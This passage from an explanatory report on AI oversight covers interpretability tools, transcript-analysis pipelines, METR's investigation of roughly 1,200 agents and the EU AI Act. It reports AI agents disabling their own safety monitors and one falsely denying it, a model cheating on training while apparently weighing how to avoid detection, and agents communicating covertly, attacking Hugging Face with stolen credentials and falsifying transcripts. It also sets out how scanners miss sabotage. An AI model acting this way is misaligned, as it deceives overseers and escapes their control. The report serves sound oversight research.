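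In another case, a user asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA explanations mentioned famous streamers, so Opus thought that Gemma had picked a well-known name and that changing the default wouldn't matter. Without the NLA, Opus had leaned towards the right answer.

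Overall, NLAs made Opus more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy rose from 74 to 81 percent on false claims but fell from 73 to 63 percent on true ones.

### Why the results differ

Karvonen and colleagues think auditing games are easier because special training leaves content in the activations that is unrelated to the conversation. If a model has learned to hide the word "moon", an auditor can look for concepts that nobody has mentioned. But the words "max" and "min" were in Gemma's prompt, so an auditor learns nothing new from a tool that reports them. The auditor needs to know that those words caused the mistake.

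*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) supports the first part of this explanation. It compared models before and after training on a narrow subject and found that the average difference in activations was often enough to identify that subject.

How easily a tool can find a trained behaviour also depends on the training method. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven methods to teach small models one of three harmless habits, such as preferring Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often, but the tools' success still varied widely between methods. The method that made one habit easiest to find often didn't do the same for another.

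Activation oracles identified the habit 41.1 percent of the time in these models, but only 16.3 percent of the time in a different model that had learned it from one of these models' answers. Szablewski and colleagues suggest this is because the original training texts had an unnatural style, and the second model wasn't trained on text in that style. Habits were also often harder to find when the researchers built them into part of a model's original training instead of adding them afterwards. Mixing in unrelated texts had no consistent effect, although the earlier study had found that it made traces harder to read.

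The best results generally required comparing the model with an earlier version of it, which an auditor may not have. The models had only about a billion parameters, so the percentages may not apply to larger ones. But the study gives good reason to doubt any tool tested on only one kind of trained model.

The results may also differ from CHIVE's because the tasks were different. Auditors in the games had to find an unknown flaw, while predictors in CHIVE had to judge a specific claim. Neither study gave both kinds of model the same task, so it isn't clear how much of the difference in results comes from the task.

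NLAs may also miss causes because of how researchers train them. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a user suggests that the person who posted about a moral dispute is in the wrong. They trained small modules to alter a model's activations as if someone had added or removed this suggestion. They trained some modules to match the activations that the changed prompt would have produced, and others to match the next-word probabilities it would have produced.

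The modules trained on activations rebuilt them better than the modules trained on probabilities, but reproduced the model's behaviour less well. For a DeepSeek model, they recovered 20.4 percent of the change in next-word probabilities, compared with 47.8 percent for the modules trained on probabilities. For a Gemma model, they could leave the probabilities further from the target than making no change. These modules are not NLAs and produce no text, but NLA training also rewards rebuilding activations, so an explanation with a high reconstruction score may still leave out what drives the behaviour.

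Im and colleagues also found that much of the suggestion's influence passed through the wording of the question and through punctuation and blank spaces. An auditor choosing which activations to read could easily skip those at punctuation and blank spaces.

### Training models on the experiments

Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE's experiments to train Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. Each model learned to predict whether a given edit would change its own earlier behaviour, using roughly 40,000 claims.

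The skill carried over to planted hints, which the training had not targeted. Before training, Qwen3-8B almost always predicted that removing a hint would change its answer, so it was right about half the time. Afterwards, it was right about 87 percent of the time when the hint was a user's opinion on a moral dispute, and 65 percent when it was a cue in an exam question. These figures are calculated from the reported error rates. The larger model also improved, but it still missed most of the hints that had changed its answer, including 89 percent of the user opinions that had done so.

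Both models also got better at judging claims from new investigations, including investigations based on automated safety tests instead of ordinary conversations. They came close to the accuracy of Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts but did not clearly exceed it, so an overseer with access to a stronger model could use that model instead. But the larger Qwen model learned from investigations it had run on itself, so the method may still work when no stronger model is available.

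Training the models to write open-ended explanations was less successful. The explanations helped weak predictors judge claims but misled strong ones, because they were confident, specific and often wrong. When asked why it had agreed with a user's opinion, the trained Qwen3-8B cited the opinion in 84 percent of cases where the opinion had influenced its answer and 82 percent of cases where it hadn't. The larger model did better, with the share of its explanations that were right about the hint's influence rising from 59 to 68 percent across both kinds of hint.

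Explanations from the untrained models did not help either, although the self-explanations that Mayne and colleagues tested did. Their study used short records with a few facts about each person, while CHIVE uses odd behaviour in long conversations, which has many more possible causes.

### Suggesting causes and testing them

Defenders of NLAs can reply that CHIVE tests them on the wrong task. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using them to suggest hypotheses, which auditors then check by other means. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Well before it switched to Russian, the NLA explanations described the user as really a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which the prompts had been translated into English but the replies had not.

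Karvonen and colleagues tested whether a model could guess such causes without an NLA. They described four behaviours from the NLA paper, including this one, without giving the causes, and asked Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 ten times each for their top five guesses. Both models' training data predated the paper. For every behaviour, each model named the published cause among its top three guesses in at least six of the ten attempts.

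This weakens the defence, but it covers only four cases, and the researchers knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions. An auditor with a list of guesses also still has to decide which one to pursue. An NLA that pointed to the right guess would save work, but NLAs gave no uplift on CHIVE, which tests a similar choice between possible causes.

In the experience of Sheshadri and colleagues, by contrast, it is easy to check a hypothesis but hard to think of the right one. The two views are compatible because the auditors start with different information. An auditor in AuditBench doesn't know what is wrong with the model and has to consider almost anything, while an auditor in CHIVE already has a strange answer to explain, which narrows the possible causes. Karvonen and colleagues accept that tools may be useful for suggesting what special training has done to a model, or for scanning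 large numbers of transcripts.

CHIVE covers only behaviour that an edit to the prompt can change sharply, and an auditor who can query the model could just run the edit. A full investigation costs only one or two dollars. The predictors also weren't allowed to change the prompt or the activations, so they couldn't, for example, replace "rabbit" with "mouse" in an NLA explanation to see whether the rhyme changes. Nobody knows how high a predictor could score under these rules.

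Auditors need these tools most for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. Karvonen and colleagues argue that the tools' failure on questions with checkable answers is a bad sign for these harder questions. But that failure doesn't prove the tools fail on the harder questions too, because an unstated suspicion might be the kind of out-of-place content they are good at finding.

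## How far should human overseers rely on explanations from AI?

Overseers can use an AI's explanation to decide where to look, but they need other evidence before they act on it. That evidence is often in records too long for anyone to read, so developers and outside investigators have other models read them. These models find things people would miss, but they also make mistakes that are hard to notice. EU law will soon require human oversight of some AI systems, but it doesn't set a standard that explanations must meet.

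### What developers do now

When testing Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic audited them using NLAs, which turn a model's activations into text. In one case, Mythos Preview had cheated on a training task, and the NLA explanations suggested that it was thinking about how to avoid detection. A record of the task can prove that the model cheated, but the claim about its thoughts is harder to confirm. NLAs sometimes invent details, so Anthropic tries to corroborate such findings with independent methods before fully trusting them.

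Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses how likely the company's models are to cause catastrophic harm by acting against human wishes. It includes Claude's own review of the assessment. Approval from Claude would be weak evidence, since a model with bad intentions would approve too. Objections are more useful, because people can check whether they are right, whoever raised them.

The same report warns that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. This also matters for later releases, because in September Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 cited the August report for its conclusion that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low.

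OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra. In its safety overview, OpenAI reports that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may have behaved better, or it may have detected the simulation or misbehaved in ways the monitoring was not set up to catch. OpenAI acknowledges in the system card that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests can show.

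### An agent's false denial

On 20 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, had weakened the systems that monitor them. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), one agent ran on GPT-6.1 Sol and switched off alerts meant for OpenAI's security team. The other ran on GPT-6 Astra and removed the monitor from a program it was working on.

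The Astra agent then told the user that it hadn't removed the monitor. A user who believed this would have thought the program still had its safeguard. The user could have found out that the monitor was gone just by comparing the program before and after the agent's work, which requires no knowledge of how Astra works.

Finding out why the agent did this is much harder. It may have lied or lost track of what it had done. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, but took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI thinks this could be "benign" over-persistence, but says it has no satisfying explanation yet. The company is developing tests of whether its models tend to evade monitoring.

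One false statement is enough to show that an overseer can't establish what an agent did by asking it, even when the question is simple and the agent has just finished the work. This doesn't contradict the finding that Astra received fewer flags than an older model. The Korea Times also reports that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off, so a missing alert doesn't prove that an agent behaved well.

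### Tools for reading transcripts

An agent's transcript records its actions and often its reasoning. One transcript can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and a developer may have thousands of them. Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce, has language models read transcripts and summarise them for people. As Transluce's *Analysis Plans* explains, the user asks a question in ordinary language, and a coding agent turns it into a plan. A plan to look for cheating on a programming test might have four steps:

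1. A database query selects 200 attempts that passed the test.
2. A language model reads each attempt separately and judges whether the agent cheated, using a written definition.
3. Another query collects the judgments.
4. A language model reads all the judgments together and groups them by type of cheating.

The queries give the same result every time, but the language model's readings may not. People can inspect the plan before the readings start and trace each result back to the step that produced it. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) adds that the model's claims cite specific items in what it read. In a demonstration, Transluce took about 15 minutes to find cases of cheating on SWE-rebench, which tests whether agents can fix recent problems in real software.

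Some findings from such tools are easy to confirm. 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, a page that describes Transluce's work, reports that GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points lower than its predecessor on a test called Terminal-Bench. Docent traced the drop to time limits, since the newer model ran out of time on 49 percent of attempts and the older one on 29 percent. Anyone with the transcripts can count the time-outs, but someone would have to rerun the test with more time to establish that they caused the whole drop.

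Transluce designed the plans because coding agents make subtle mistakes when they analyse data. They may misread its format, make unjustified assumptions, or pick unusual examples and describe them misleadingly. A reader can't see these mistakes in the final summary.

The plans make a check possible but don't ensure that anyone does it. Users can choose to approve readings automatically, and the coding agent can override that choice when it submits a plan, either to require approval or to skip it. Approval also comes before the readings, so it covers the method but not the findings. Citations help afterwards only if people open them, and they don't point to passages the model overlooked.

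Government testers recommend more checks. The UK's AI Security Institute worked with Meridian Labs on a similar tool, which uses "scanners" to search transcripts for one thing at a time, such as a refusal. Its guide, *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, advises people to read some transcripts themselves before designing a scanner, then compare some of the scanner's results with known correct answers. If the question is subjective, such as whether an output was harmful, several people may need to judge the same cases. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) contributed to this guidance, and CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes using such tools to find cheating in its own tests.

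Overseers who read only the transcripts a scanner flags will miss any sabotage it fails to flag. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 transcripts contain sabotage, and a scanner catches 9 of them but also wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. Overseers who read all of the roughly 109 flagged transcripts will find those 9. The tenth is among about 9,890 unflagged transcripts, and reading 100 of those at random gives about a 1 percent chance of finding it. To learn how much the scanner misses, overseers have to test it on transcripts they already know contain sabotage, including some made for the purpose.

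Docent also lets experts label transcripts, and Transluce suggests using the labels to inform its AI judges. A team that does this should set aside some labels for testing. Otherwise, the test will measure how well the judge learned the examples it was given.

### How METR investigated 1,200 agents

The largest public test of this approach so far followed a real incident in July 2026. OpenAI gave agents a set of hacking tests and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unauthorised message board. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, describes how outside researchers tried to find out what had happened.

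Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had over 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They couldn't read all this, so they used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to search it and pick out excerpts for people to read. These agents often managed other agents, and together they wrote well over a thousand pages. The investigators used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free.

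Several of the checks compared the data with something other than an analysis agent's opinion.

| Question | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Did the transcripts include the agents that wrote the messages? | Trace 100 randomly chosen messages back to the transcripts | The agents in the transcripts wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages |
| Were the reconstructed times right? | Compare them with exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions | METR considered the method reasonably well validated |
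| Had the search for messages missed many? | Examine the board's other 18.8 million entries with an OpenAI researcher | They did not look like intentional communication |
| Had agents falsified their transcripts? | Have a model search every transcript | It found 96 with clear evidence but missed several other cases |

The investigators also tried to spot-check what the analysis agents wrote, but this was difficult because a message or a line of reasoning made little sense without a lot of context, and the agents' reports were long and hard to follow. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR didn't notice some of the errors for some time and expects that others remain. It thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of them, but that people could not have done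 the work in the time available without AI.

The definition given to a model can also change its findings. When METR had a model look for agents that were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts, the model counted at least 20 percent. Earlier searches with looser criteria had found around 50 percent.

GPT-5.6 Sol was a questionable choice of investigator because it was the model behind about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to private Hugging Face code, with a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first account may have made the behaviour sound too concerning,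 because other agents had approved it. A second opinion from the same model is therefore a poor check on the first. METR saw no sign that Sol lied in its analysis, but isn't confident that it would have noticed a lie.

METR's account of what the agents did is stronger than its account of why. OpenAI had shut down the main model involved, so the investigators couldn't use CHIVE's method of changing the instructions and seeing whether the model behaves differently. They had to infer motives largely from the agents' chains of thought, which can leave out important influences. But the agents showed little interest in manipulating their reasoning, though many wanted to disguise their actions, and they seemed to assume that the automatic scorer would not read the reasoning. This makes it more believable than a statement written for an investigator.

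OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report and chose the period the investigation covered. METR took no payment and writes that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted in the report.

### The case for specialised assistants

METR used a general-purpose model, but Jacob Steinhardt, a co-founder of Transluce, argued in 2026 that people need AI assistants trained specifically for oversight. He thinks ordinary chatbots won't be better than people at oversight until AI is better than people in general, which would be too late. Specialised assistants could surpass people at it sooner, and people outside the leading AI companies could build them.

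Steinhardt's argument depends on the claim that many findings about AI systems are hard to make but easy to verify. For example, finding a request that leads a coding assistant to put malicious code in a user's program may take a very long search, but others can then repeat the request and look at the code. Developers can therefore train an AI to make such findings by rewarding it for each one that passes the check. Transluce trained models to search for harmful behaviour, with another language model as the judge. The searches covered over 40 million tokens and found models that encouraged self-harm. Steinhardt also cites the neuron descriptions by Choi and colleagues, in which a small trained model did better than a much larger general one.

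The questions that overseers ask can be divided into what happened, what could happen and why it happened. An assistant can test an answer to "why" by changing the supposed cause and checking whether the behaviour changes as predicted.

Steinhardt would judge a complete assistant by whether people who have used it can correctly answer probing questions about the AI system. This is a better standard than whether they are satisfied with the assistant or trust it, but it requires questions with known answers. Steinhardt acknowledges that nobody has settled how to evaluate assistants when human judgment is unreliable.

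The claim that verification is easy holds best for findings that something can happen. For example, one transcript can prove that a model cheated. But an overseer deciding whether to release a model usually needs to know that it never cheats, which no transcript can prove. METR's experience also suggests that checking what happened can be slow even with complete records, though an assistant trained to write checkable reports might have made it easier.

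Some questions have no easy check. A critic of Steinhardt's proposal gave as examples cheating subtle enough to fool expert programmers and a model that deliberately does poor safety research. Steinhardt replied that he hoped such properties could be broken down into simpler concepts that people or assistants can verify. This seems plausible for a program with a hidden flaw, because someone can test its parts, but less convincing for a model that chooses a slightly worse experiment each time, since every choice may look reasonable.

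Training on an assistant's findings creates another problem. If developers train a model until the overseer stops objecting, the model may learn to avoid the overseer's notice instead of behaving better. Using the assistant only for audits reduces this risk but, as the critic pointed out, also makes the assistant less useful. Steinhardt agreed with most of this. He questioned whether developers should keep training models on human feedback as they do now. He hopes that studying how training data affects behaviour will lead to better methods, but this leaves open which findings developers can safely train on today.

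The critic also thought the proposal assumed that models would not try to deceive the overseer. Steinhardt answered that a sufficiently powerful overseer could catch them. He was less worried about the overseer itself, because it can be much smaller than the leading models and so is less likely to have developed strange properties. But a small overseer may also miss more. The critic replied that a model could learn, as it became more capable, to deceive an overseer that is already better than people at judging its work. Neither had evidence that could settle this.

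### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act regulates high-risk AI systems, including many that companies use to judge loan or job applications. Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Developers must also supply instructions that cover the system's capabilities and limits.

Article 14 requires human oversight. Overseers must understand the system, be able to stop it, be able to disregard or reverse its output, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on it too much. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the Act requires at least two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some uses by police and border authorities.

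Article 86 lets people ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of some decisions made using AI. It applies when an organisation relies on certain high-risk systems for a decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on someone, and that person thinks the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. A rejected loan applicant would get it from the bank, not from the company that built the model.

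The bank might be tempted to pass on whatever reasons the model wrote, even if they were unfaithful. Article 86 doesn't mention any test of faithfulness, such as changing the applicant's details to see whether the model's answer changes as its explanation implies.

Most of these duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as judging loan applications, and from 2 August 2028 to those in products that already have their own safety rules. The right in Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act and was originally due to start on 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the amendment also postponed the rules for classifying those, so it is unclear how far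 people can use this right before December 2027.

### Matching the check to the use

An explanation needs more checking when an overseer uses it as evidence than when they use it to decide where to look. A bad suggestion may waste an afternoon, but a false statement used as evidence could lead a company to release a dangerous model.

| Use of the explanation | Example | Check it needs |
|---|---|---|
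| Suggesting what to examine | NLA text mentions avoiding detection, so a researcher looks for cheating | Follow up the suggestion by another method, and also look where the explanation doesn't point |
| Sorting cases | A scanner picks out 109 of 10,000 transcripts for people to read | Measure misses and false alarms on cases with known answers, including some made for the purpose |
| Serving as evidence | An agent reports that it left a monitor in place | Compare the report with records the agent couldn't alter; for a claim about a cause, change the cause and run the system again |
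| Settling a decision | A bank refuses a loan, or a developer releases a model | Have someone with the authority to overrule the system examine the underlying evidence, and don't let the explanation decide the matter alone |
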